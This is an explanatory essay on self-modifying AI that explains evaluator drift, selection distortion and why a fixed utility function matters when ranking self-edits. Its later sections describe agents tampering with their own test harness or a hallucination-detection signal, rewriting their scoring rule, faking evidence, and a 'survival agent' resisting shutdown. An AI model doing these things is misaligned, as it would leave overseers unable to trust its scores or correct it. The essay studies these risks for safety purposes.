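# Keeping the utility function fixed while testing self-modifying AI, and the problem of evaluator drift

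## Self-modification, utility functions and evaluators

A self-modifying AI system can change the parts of itself that determine its behaviour: its code, prompts, stored memory, model weights or goals. It usually tests each candidate change and keeps it only if the result is good enough. The test needs a criterion of what counts as good, and that criterion can also change, because someone revises it, the system interferes with it, or it shifts unnoticed. Whether the criterion should stay fixed while candidates are being tested is an old question in the theory of rational agents that has recently become a practical one. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that gets better at improving itself. They found 173 up to mid-October 2026, 153 of them from that year.

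### One pass through the loop

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) wrapped in a program that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. This program is ordinary code, so a developer can give the agent its own source and ask for an improvement. For example, an agent that can only overwrite whole files, which is slow, might write itself a tool for replacing single lines. A separate test program then runs the edited version in isolation, gives it 100 programming tasks, runs the checks that come with each task and counts how many tasks pass. If the old version passed 50 and the new one passes 56, the test program keeps the edit and the new version gets the next request for an improvement, but if the new one passes only 45, the test program discards the edit and the old version stays in use.

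In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran a loop much like this for 15 iterations, at a cost of about 7,000 dollars, and their agent did give itself finer editing tools. Its success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real code repositories, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, but not steadily. Version 13 solved only 27% of the tasks, and version 14 solved 53%. The loop could recover from version 13's setback because each new edit starts from the best version so far, which need not be the latest.

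"Best" had an exact meaning there. Write $p$ for the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ for the cost per task in dollars and $t$ for the time per task in seconds. The score of a version was then

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

with half of it forfeited on a timeout. Suppose the old agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at 2 dollars and 120 seconds each, and the edited one solves 56 at 4 dollars and 150 seconds. The old agent scores 0.60 and the edited one 0.555, so the edit loses although it solves more tasks. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 the scores would be 0.54 and 0.558, and the same edit would win.

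Loops also differ in how they use scores. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every version that compiles and can still edit code, and discards the rest. It tests versions in stages, first on 10 tasks, then on about 50 more, and tests only the top scorers on 200. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the parent of the next edit, but weak versions still have some chance. The best agent after 80 iterations had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

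The line-editing tool is what this field calls a *proposal*, a change that an AI system suggests to its own code, prompts, weights or goals. The *evaluator* is the procedure that uses a utility function to score proposals. It may be a test suite, an LLM judge or a panel of people. A *round*, which some papers call an epoch, is a period of testing in which the evaluator compares proposals.

### Policy, utility and expected utility

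A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened so far. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, ranking them by preference. The *expected utility* of an action is the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. An action with a 70% chance of utility 1 and a 30% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.7.

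Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make this exact for an agent that acts over time. Let $h$ be the history of actions and observations so far, $a$ the next action and $e$ the observation that follows it. The utility function $u$ gives each history a value between 0 and 1. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, taking action $a$ is worth

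$$Q^{\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected utility of everything still to come and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. That is the standard case, in which the agent cannot touch itself. To let it do so, Everitt and colleagues enlarge the action: each one now consists of a move in the world together with a choice of the policy, or of the utility function, that will be in force at the next step. An agent that leaves itself alone simply chooses the current one again.

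Their example is a chess program that earns a reward for legal moves and wins and communicates through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can enter a command instead of a move and reset its utility function to always return 1. The designer wanted it to play good chess, but after the reset every position has the maximum utility, so all the program has left to do is stop anyone from changing the function back.

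Today's agents rarely have an explicit utility function of this sort. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an LLM agent as the model's weights and a surrounding scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which together produce the policy. A self-improving agent may change either the weights or the scaffold, and neither needs to contain a formula that ranks outcomes.

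### The agent's utility function and the tester's

In Robeyns and colleagues' loop, the tester used the formula only to choose which version would make the next edit and which version to build on. The formula never altered the weights of the underlying model. The agent's behaviour on a task came from its training and its prompts. If it makes sense to ascribe a utility function to such an agent at all, one would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, and it could differ a good deal from the formula.

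The two functions are the same when the agent is its own tester. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises expected utility. It uses the same function to choose ordinary actions and to judge rewrites, including rewrites of the function itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent likewise modifies itself only if its present function assigns the modified future a strictly higher value. Many practical systems fall in between. In Zhang and colleagues' loop, the parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark results and uses them to propose the next feature. The tester's measure therefore shapes what the agent tries to build, but the scoring happens outside the agent.

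"Drift" can refer to a change in the agent's goals or in the tester's criterion. Goertzel's *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (August 2008) describes "goal drift", in which a system starts with one top-level goal, revises its code many times for other reasons, and ends up with a different goal by accident. Goertzel treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mapping and asked which goals would survive it, though he said he had proved nothing. His subject was the function an agent acts on. That function and the tester's criterion can each change without the other, unless the agent and tester share one function, in which case any change to it affects both.

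### True score and proxy score

The *true score* of a system is how well it meets the goal its designers care about. The *proxy score* is the measurable stand-in that the evaluator computes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a tester cannot just compute the true score. Whether an update is an improvement depends on how the program behaves over unlimited time and on every input, but the automated gate that accepts or rejects the update must decide in finite time. The paper names two desirable properties for a gate, soundness (it never accepts a proposal that fails to raise the true score) and completeness (it never rejects one that does).

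Chen and colleagues write the gap as a sum. For a candidate $c$,

$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c),$$

where $r$ is the score during development, $u$ the true score and $e$ the error. They then split the error into a systematic bias $b(c)$, such as a judge's preference for long answers, and random noise. Zhang and colleagues' loop rests on the assumption that the error is small where it counts: they state that a higher benchmark score should indicate a better coder, and therefore a better editor of its own code. Their agents did carry over to a benchmark they had not trained on. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, against 14.2% for the initial agent. That is decent evidence about coding. It says less about anything the two benchmarks both leave out, such as security.

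### Notation for a system whose judge can change

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, provide symbols that keep the parts of the loop separate. The system at time $t$ is

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the hardware and basic execution environment, $A_t$ the lasting artifacts such as memory, skills, tools and workflows, and $\theta_t$ the model's parameters. The updater $U_t$ generates candidate changes and the evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice among them. One pass through the loop then looks like this:

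$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star}).$$

The updater generates a set of candidates $\mathcal{D}_t$ from the current system and its recent experience $X_t$. One candidate, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, is selected under $J_t$, and committing it produces the next system. In the coding example, the updater is the agent editing its own source code, and the evaluator is the 100 tasks with their scoring rule. The line-editing tool is added to $A_t$, while the parameters $\theta_t$ stay frozen.

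Notation varies across the literature. Robeyns and colleagues use $U$ for utility. Moser and colleagues use $J$ for the true score, whereas Gong and colleagues use it for an evaluator that may be wrong and add a subscript to show that the evaluator can change. A fixed evaluator is the special case $J_{t+1} = J_t$, and any departure from it is an event to record separately. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish a "criterion change", which alters the evaluator or the definition of success, from changes to the system's retained state and changes to the procedure that proposes updates.

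### How a criterion moves

*Evaluator drift* is a change over time in the criteria an evaluator uses to score proposals, whatever the cause. The causes differ in who changes the criteria and whether anyone knows they have changed.

The system under test may change the evaluator, its settings or its records, which is called *evaluator tampering*. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to modify its test harness, the code that runs the tests, whereas an earlier version would have had to bypass a permission check directly. The old tests then no longer detect the behaviour.

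Developers may also design the evaluator to change. When it is a learned judge, many loops retrain or rewrite it as they run, and *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) collects a number of examples. One system retrains its reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is, on cases where it disagreed with a general-purpose evaluator. Another calibrates a judge of image edits against human scores before using it to train the editor. These revisions may well improve the judge, but Chen and colleagues point out that scores from different rounds are then no longer on the same scale, so they can rise solely because the judge changed.

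Human raters' judgments drift unintentionally. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) re-examines a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker who passed most of the attention checks improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and then declined before partly recovering. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, although the rate was flat within each batch. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such shifts within a single rater pass into reward models trained on human preferences.

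Much the same happens with models that providers serve over the internet. For *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini model labelled a set of answers, then relabelled 150 of them a day later, with no change on the researchers' side. It changed the label on 24 of the 75 answers it had first marked as endorsing a claim, and moved no other answers to that label. A Claude model given the same 150 answers agreed with its own earlier labels in 95.3% of cases. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) explains that when the score on a quality dashboard falls, the team watching it cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed.

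Finally, someone with authority over the evaluator may deliberately change it, for instance by replacing an LLM judge with a newer version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such swaps on a fixed pool of research proposals. One new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. A new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when the top 30% were selected, 59% of the selection changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found shifts in severity in all five version updates it examined for essay marking, in no consistent direction. Authorisation therefore establishes who is responsible for a change, but the effect of the change on the scores still has to be measured. Gong and colleagues hold that approval of a change to the evaluator must rest with an authority that the proposed update cannot itself modify or replace.

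The categories partly overlap, since a version update that the provider has authorised can reach the customer as unnoticed drift. Such updates can undermine even a careful schedule of evaluator changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes evaluators only between rounds, but it lists provider-side updates among the things that could break its assumption that the evaluator stays constant within a round.

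### Selection distortion

*Selection distortion* occurs when an evaluator accepts wrong proposals because it is biased. Gong and colleagues distinguish it from drift because it can happen even when the evaluator does not change. In their example, a coding agent finds a repair that works by bypassing a permission. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks but does not check permissions will favour this repair in every round by the same standard.

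They also propose measuring the effect by subtracting the average risk of all the candidates on offer from the average risk of those the evaluator selects. If two proposals are equally likely, and one leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%, the average risk on offer is 20%. An evaluator that always picks the riskier one adds ten percentage points of risk through selection alone. Calculating the average risk on offer requires keeping the rejected proposals.

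Random error is a separate problem that can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop scores 99 proposals, none better than the starting system, and accepts each one that scores higher than the current best. If the errors are independent, it accepts 4.2 proposals on average, and with normally distributed errors the final score exceeds the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. On a 100-task test where the system has a 50% chance of passing each task, one standard deviation is 5 points, so the loop would show a gain of 12 or 13 points without any real improvement. Real loops reuse the same tasks, which correlates the errors, and Chen and colleagues offer the figure only as a reference point.

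*PromptOps* (2026) uses "drift" differently. It defines "judge drift" as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the standard people intended, caused by a change in the cases the judge receives. The judge's criteria have not changed, so this is not evaluator drift in the sense above, though the proxy score has still diverged from the true one. A bias can also turn into drift. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may grow stronger from round to round.

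## The case for a fixed utility function during testing

A biased evaluator can still rank two versions of a system correctly if it treats both alike, but its rankings become unreliable if the bias changes between scorings. Suppose a judge gives every proposal ten points too many. The scores are wrong, but the ranking is unaffected. If the judge instead becomes ten points more generous at noon, afternoon proposals gain an advantage over morning ones, and a tester who compares the two will tend to accept the afternoon ones regardless of merit.

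### The argument from comparison

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. To accept a proposal as an improvement, a tester must rank the changed system above the present one.
2. Ranking two systems requires one scale on which both have a place.
3. A utility function supplies one scale. If the function changes after the present system gets its score and before the changed system does, the two scores lie on two scales.
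4. Therefore, comparing those two scores does not rank the systems, and gives no ground for accepting the proposal.

The argument also applies to loops that keep proposals without ranking them, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They still use scores to choose which versions become parents and which one to return at the end, so a changing scale distorts both choices.

Using two scales is also harmless when someone can convert one into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a tester knew that a new judge added exactly 12 points to every system's score, they could subtract them. But changing the judge rarely shifts every score by the same amount. In Zhang and Yang's test, the new Mistral judge changed more than half of the top selection, which a constant shift could not have done because it would have kept the systems in the same order.

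The conclusion doesn't depend on who changed the function or why. Revising a judge between two tests spoils the comparison just as tampering would, even if the revision makes the judge more accurate. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that loops with a fixed test work because the target stays the same long enough for "improvement" to mean something.

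### Splitting a change in score

Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the old and new versions of the system, and $J_0$ and $J_1$ the old and new evaluators. The tester sees $J_0(S_0)$ and then $J_1(S_1)$. Adding and subtracting $J_0(S_1)$, the score that the old evaluator would give the new version, splits the difference in two:

$$J_1(S_1)-J_0(S_0)=\underbrace{\left[J_0(S_1)-J_0(S_0)\right]}_{\text{change in the system}}+\underbrace{\left[J_1(S_1)-J_0(S_1)\right]}_{\text{change of evaluator}}.$$

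Suppose the old version scores 60 under the old evaluator and the new version scores 70 under the new one. That looks like a gain of 10. The tester then runs the new version through the old evaluator, and it scores 58. The split is

$$70-60=(58-60)+(70-58)=-2+12.$$

The apparent gain of 10 combines a loss of 2 in performance with an increase of 12 caused by the change in the evaluator. The new version is worse than the old one by the only standard that anyone has applied to both.

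It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject a real improvement. Suppose the old evaluator gives the old version 60 and the new version 66, but a stricter replacement gives the new version 55. A tester who compares 55 with the original 60 will see a loss of 5 instead of a gain of 6, and will discard the new version.

When the evaluator stays fixed, the second bracket is zero and the tester needs only two scores. When it changes, the tester needs a third, which means keeping the old evaluator in working order. A fourth score, for the old version under the new evaluator, is also informative. Suppose it is 65:

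| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 65 |
| New version | 58 | 70 |

The proposal now lowers the score by 2 under the old evaluator and raises it by 5 under the new one. Both splits of the 10 points are correct arithmetic ($-2+12$ and $5+5$), but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the proposal was an improvement. Choosing between them requires a reason to trust one evaluator over the other. If the fourth score had been 72, the new version would be 2 points worse under both evaluators, and no such reason would be needed.

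Sometimes the system contributes nothing to a change in its score. The search in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* replaces its AI code reviewer at set checkpoints and discards the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The leading coding agent's review score can therefore change at a checkpoint even though its code stays the same.

The paper's appendix contains an inequality with the same structure. It concerns the choice among candidate reviewers when the criterion for choosing them changes. Let $Q(e)$ be the score of reviewer $e$ under the present criterion and $Q'(e)$ its score under the next one. Suppose the search estimates the present scores to within $\eta$, and that the change of criterion moves no reviewer's score by more than $\delta$. If $a$ is the current reviewer and $b$ the one chosen to follow it, the fall in the recorded score has a limit:

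$$Q(a)-Q'(b)\ \le\ 2\eta+\delta.$$

Choosing by imperfect estimates can lower the recorded score by up to $2\eta$, and changing the criterion can lower it by up to $\delta$ more. With an estimation error of $\eta = 1$ point and a possible shift of $\delta = 12$ points, the score can fall by up to 14 points, compared with 2 if the criterion is fixed.

Educational testing provides a real example. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what American pupils know. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 results suggested a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight rise among 13-year-olds. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected that the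 declines were real.

Education Week (1990) covered a later analysis that found a slight decline between 1984 and 1986 for all three ages and a recovery by 1988. Officials still declined to report the 1986 figures. The problem probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysis ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Here the measure had changed even though the questions hadn't, which suggests that an evaluator has to include the whole procedure around the test items.

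### When a search pools many trials

Self-improvement loops seldom decide on one score. They collect pass-or-fail results for each agent over hours or days and add them up, which turns the demand for a fixed utility function into a statistical assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, state it explicitly. Their system grows a tree of coding agents, each an edited copy of its parent, and defines an agent's utility as its average success over all the benchmark tasks. At each step the search either creates a new agent or runs an existing one on a single task. The assumption is that for any agent $a$ and task $d$, the chance of success is the same at every time $t$:

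$$\Pr(O_t=1\mid a,d)=p_{a,d}\quad\text{for all }t,$$

where $O_t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This property is called stationarity.

Stationarity permits noise, so a judge that passes the same answer seven times in ten satisfies the assumption if it would still pass that answer at the same rate next week. Updating the judge can violate the assumption, and so can a test machine that keeps files from an earlier trial, which is why Wang and colleagues assume that the environment resets between trials. An agent that remembered tasks it had already seen would also violate the assumption, even if the judge were stable.

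Without stationarity, pooling trials can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose agent A passes 70% of tasks under a lenient judge and 50% under a strict one, while agent B passes 75% and 55%. B is better by 5 points under either judge. But A is older, so 80 of its 100 trials took place before the judge became strict, compared with 20 of B's 100. A has 56 + 10 = 66 passes and B has 15 + 44 = 59, so A leads by 7 points.

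In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two pass rates before the change, $s$ the drop that the stricter judge causes in both, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the share of each agent's trials that came before it. The expected gap between the pooled rates is

$$(p_A-p_B)+(w_A-w_B)\,s,$$

which here is $-5+0.6\times 20=7$ points. More testing doesn't help. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, the gap stays at 7 points while its standard error falls from about 7 points to about 2, so the wrong answer only looks more certain.

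In a self-improving system, ancestors get a larger share of the early trials than their descendants, because an agent can't be tested before it exists. An evaluator that grows stricter over time therefore favours ancestors, while one that grows more lenient favours descendants and raises scores in the same way real progress would.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools more widely still. When it chooses an agent to modify, it goes by the record of that agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

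$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{passes in the clade of }a}{\text{passes}+\text{failures in the clade of }a}.$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, the capacity of a lineage to produce good agents. If an agent has passed 4 of 10 trials and its two children 7 of 10 and 9 of 20, its estimated CMP is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Each result counts towards every ancestor, so a batch of trials under an altered judge disturbs all of their estimates. The search then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible pass rate for each agent based on these counts and expands the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose estimate is mistakenly the highest will therefore tend to get more of the budget.

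A control experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* measured how much old scores still affect rankings after an evaluator is replaced. When the search kept the old scores, the rankings before and after the replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90. When it erased them, the correlation fell well below 1 and stayed there. This shows that when old and new scores are pooled, a replaced evaluator can continue to determine the ranking, though it doesn't prove that the ranking produced after erasing the old scores was better.

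### Three systems that keep scoring outside the agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent modify only its own repository, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The agent may not alter the underlying language model, the rules for maintaining the archive or the rule for choosing parents. On Polyglot, the agents never saw the results of the benchmark's own tests.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and both did worse than the full one. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, and progress tapered off quickly. In the second, each edit started from the latest working version instead of any version in the archive, so one bad edit made later improvement harder. The gains also carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet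 used in the search, the initial agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

A fixed test can still overstate improvement, because the search picks the agent that scores best on it. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting scores are almost equal, so the smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the tasks used for selection, or was luck.

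The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the same kind of boundary and changes how the search uses the scores. The utility of an agent is still its pass rate, but the choice of parent depends on the clade. Wang and colleagues checked whether this was a better guide by comparing each method's estimate with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with estimates weighted by the number of trials behind them, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate, 0.44 for the measure Robeyns and colleagues used and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They then gave all three systems the same initial agent and up to 800 trials:

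| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

A difference of 3.4 points on 60 tasks is two tasks, so the savings in computing time are the more convincing result. In a larger run of 8,000 trials on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also outperformed its ancestor on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, scoring 40.1% against 34.8%. A fixed utility function evidently leaves a lot of room to improve the search, because a tester can change how scores guide the next experiment without changing what counts as a good agent.

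The theory behind the system also depends on a fixed utility function. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with exact knowledge of each clade's prospects could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes stationarity. It also makes the simplifying assumptions that only the final agent matters, that each self-modification uses one unit of budget, and that finding proofs uses none.

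*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of the system editable than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handcrafted procedure turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, and the agent can't change that procedure. *Hyperagents* puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes modifications into one program, which can rewrite both. In the main experiments, the agents still could not change how the system chose parents or evaluated candidates. Fixing parent selection let the researchers isolate the effect of self-modification, though they also tried an editable version in preliminary tests. They credit keeping these parts fixed with improving stability and safety, but also count it as a limit on full self-modification.

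The approach worked outside coding, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine mostly failed. In paper review, agents had to predict conference decisions, and the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. Some of that rise came from correcting the format of the answers, which was the only reason the initial agent scored 0. In a robotics task, the agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The agents were writing a utility function for another learner, but they could not change the measure of their own success, which was how well the trained robot performed.

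The improved modification procedure also carried over to a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. A basic agent improved by 0.62 within 50 iterations with that procedure, compared with 0 with the original. On Polyglot, HyperAgents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, with its score rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

A stable scale also helps agents track their own progress. One agent built a performance tracker that logged each generation's score, subtracted the average of an earlier window of generations from the average of the latest one, and treated a positive result as improvement. Other agents kept notes on which generation had done best and which change had overcorrected. These methods assume that scores from different generations are comparable. If the evaluator had become more lenient between the two windows, the tracker would have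 shown progress where there was none, and the next edits would have been based on that error.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument supports keeping the utility function fixed within a round, while the tester is comparing proposals. It doesn't rule out changing the function between rounds, as long as no comparison mixes scores from the old and new functions. After a change, the tester can avoid this by rescoring the surviving versions with the new function.

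The argument also doesn't show that the utility function is a good one. A function that always returns 1, like the one in Everitt and colleagues' chess example, is fixed but gives every agent the same score. A function that rewards failing tests is fixed too, but it would consistently rank agents in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which accepted changes kept passing their tests although the robot never succeeded at the target task.

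A fixed evaluator can also become less reliable with use. Each time a loop selects on the same tasks, it has another chance to fit quirks specific to those tasks, and under enough selection pressure the true score may fall while the test score rises. A fixed test can also stop being informative. When Iacob and colleagues ran a long search under a fixed evaluation, it stalled because all the strong candidates looked about the same. Both problems are reasons to revise an evaluator eventually, but not in the middle of a comparison.

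Revising the evaluator between rounds makes long-run progress harder to measure. A claim that a system has improved over ten rounds compares the first version with the last, and premise 2 applies to that comparison too. Chen and colleagues therefore require a fixed audit set, a collection of test tasks that stays the same throughout, for any claim that gains accumulate. A developer can change the evaluator every round and still measure long-run progress, but only with another measure that stays the same across all rounds.

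Finally, an evaluator can still change when it is out of the agent's reach. The boundary in these three systems guards against edits by the agent, but it doesn't stop a provider from updating a judge model. It also protects only what the designers thought to put outside it. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent altered the signal that the researchers were using to detect its hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

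## What goes wrong when the AI can alter its own scoring

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors keep the scoring rule for their benchmarks out of the agent's reach. If a developer drops that restriction, a proposal can change the rule along with the agent's tools and prompts, and the loop scores each changed system by its own changed rule. The highest-scoring proposal is then the one that changes the rule to give the maximum score whatever the system does.

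### The argument from incentive

Suppose a loop scores its agent from 0 to 100, and the agent currently scores 50. One proposal adds a good editing tool and raises the score to 56. Another leaves the agent unchanged and rewrites the scoring rule to return 100. The loop accepts the rewritten rule and then can't undo the mistake through its own procedure, because restoring the old rule would cut the score to about 50. Every proposal that keeps the new rule scores 100. A loop that requires a strictly higher score will therefore never accept another change, while one that accepts ties will accept any of these proposals, even one that breaks the agent.

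The alteration can be much less crude. Suppose an agent could edit the formula of Robeyns and colleagues, which weighs solved tasks, cost and speed. An agent that scores 0.60 at 2 dollars per task could move all the weight to cost and score 0.80 without otherwise changing, and the edit might look like a sensible preference for cheap agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a system also revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures.

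This can happen by chance, even if a high score is not the system's goal. If each proposal independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the rule in this way, a run of 1,000 proposals has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does, and the loop will select it because it scores highest. A system that can predict how the loop will respond may alter the rule sooner by proposing the change deliberately.

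The argument holds only if a proposal can change the scoring rule and the new rule scores the proposal that introduced it. If the old rule scored that proposal instead, the rewritten rule would earn the unchanged agent 50 points and the editing tool would win.

### Hedonistic agents and Theorem 14

Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this argument for an agent that plans ahead. In their model of utility self-modification, each action $a$ pairs a move in the world, $\check a$, with the agent's next utility function, $u_{\text{next}}$. A *hedonistic agent* values each future by the utility function it will have then:

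$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{next}}(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\,\right].$$

This is the standard formula for expected utility, with $u_{\text{next}}$ in place of the current function $u$. The agent simultaneously chooses its move and the function that will score that move.

The constant function $\mathbf{1}$ returns 1 for every history. By Theorem 14, for any move $\check a$, good or bad, the policy that always chooses $(\check a, \mathbf{1})$ is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher hedonistic value after any history.

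The proof compares this policy with a ceiling. Utility functions in the model return at most 1, so no policy can be worth more than

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The policy that alters the utility function receives exactly 1 at every step, so it gets the highest possible score. A policy that leaves the function unchanged can match that score only if it is certain to receive utility 1 at every step.

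The theorem shows that a hedonistic agent no longer has any reason to prefer good behaviour to bad, so its performance can be arbitrarily poor when measured by the original utility function. The theorem holds for any move, so it doesn't predict that the agent will behave badly.

The definition's formula predicts later moves as if the agent's present policy would go on choosing them, although an agent with a new utility function would adopt a new policy. Everitt and colleagues show that an equivalent theorem holds when the agent predicts its later behaviour correctly, so the incentive to self-modify does not depend on this mistake. The incentive disappears only if the agent also judges the future by its present utility function, as a realistic agent does.

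The paper connects the hedonistic case with reinforcement learning because a reinforcement learning agent optimises whatever utility it receives at each step. Such an agent learns from a numerical reward after each action. The model is idealised, since it lets the agent make any self-modification at any time and assumes that the agent knows what each one does. A real system would first have to discover that it could modify itself.

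### What the reset is worth to the chess program

The chess program of Everitt and colleagues discovers it through the bug that lets it reset its utility function to always return 1. For illustration, let the discount factor be 0.9 and let honest play earn an average utility of 0.6 per step. The two options are then worth

$$\text{honest play: }\frac{0.6}{1-0.9}=6,\qquad \text{altered function: }\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10.$$

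A hedonistic program resets its function. Suppose it then plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function, for a total of 1. The apparent gain of 4 splits in the same way as any other change in score across two evaluators:

$$10-6=(1-6)+(10-1)=-5+9.$$

The program has become 5 points worse at what its designer wanted, and the new function adds 9 points unrelated to chess.

The program would also give up reward to get this result. If it had to spend four steps earning nothing while it looked for the bug, the reset would still be worth $0.9^4\times 10\approx 6.6$, more than the 6 from honest play, but five steps would be too many. An agent that gives more weight to the future will sacrifice more for control of its own score. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest play is worth 60 and the reset 100, so the program would spend as many as 50 steps looking for the bug.

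After the agent has reset its own scoring, only an interruption can lower its total. Everitt and colleagues therefore name the "survival agent" as the main risk of hedonistic design: a system whose only goal is to keep running, and which might be hard for people to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which is hard to get rid of even though it is very simple. They also allow for a milder result, in which the altered agent is indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each result. Their model doesn't include a designer who can change the function back, so they don't prove that the agent would resist repair, though their theorem makes it plausible.

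### Criterion, evidence and records

A system can raise its score without changing its utility function. The chess program could tamper with the software that runs the board, making that software report wins that never happened. The function would still reward winning, but its input would be false. A program that kept its scores in a file could also edit the file.

| What the system alters | Chess program | Coding loop | Does Theorem 14 apply? |
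|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Its utility function, now always 1 | The formula that turns results into a score | Yes |
| The evidence | The board software, which reports false wins | The test output or logs that the formula reads | No |
| The records | The file of past results | The stored scores of earlier versions | No |

Everitt and colleagues say that their results concern changes to the utility function and leave open whether an agent would corrupt the observations it takes as input. They call such corruption wireheading, do not count it as self-modification, and treat it in a companion paper. Gong and colleagues similarly describe reward tampering as direct interference with the channel that carries the measurement.

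The incentive to corrupt the evidence can be just as large. If the program's utility is the last reward it received, and it can control that reward, then faking a reward of 1 at every step is also worth 10, because the same ceiling applies. The program can do this without changing its utility function.

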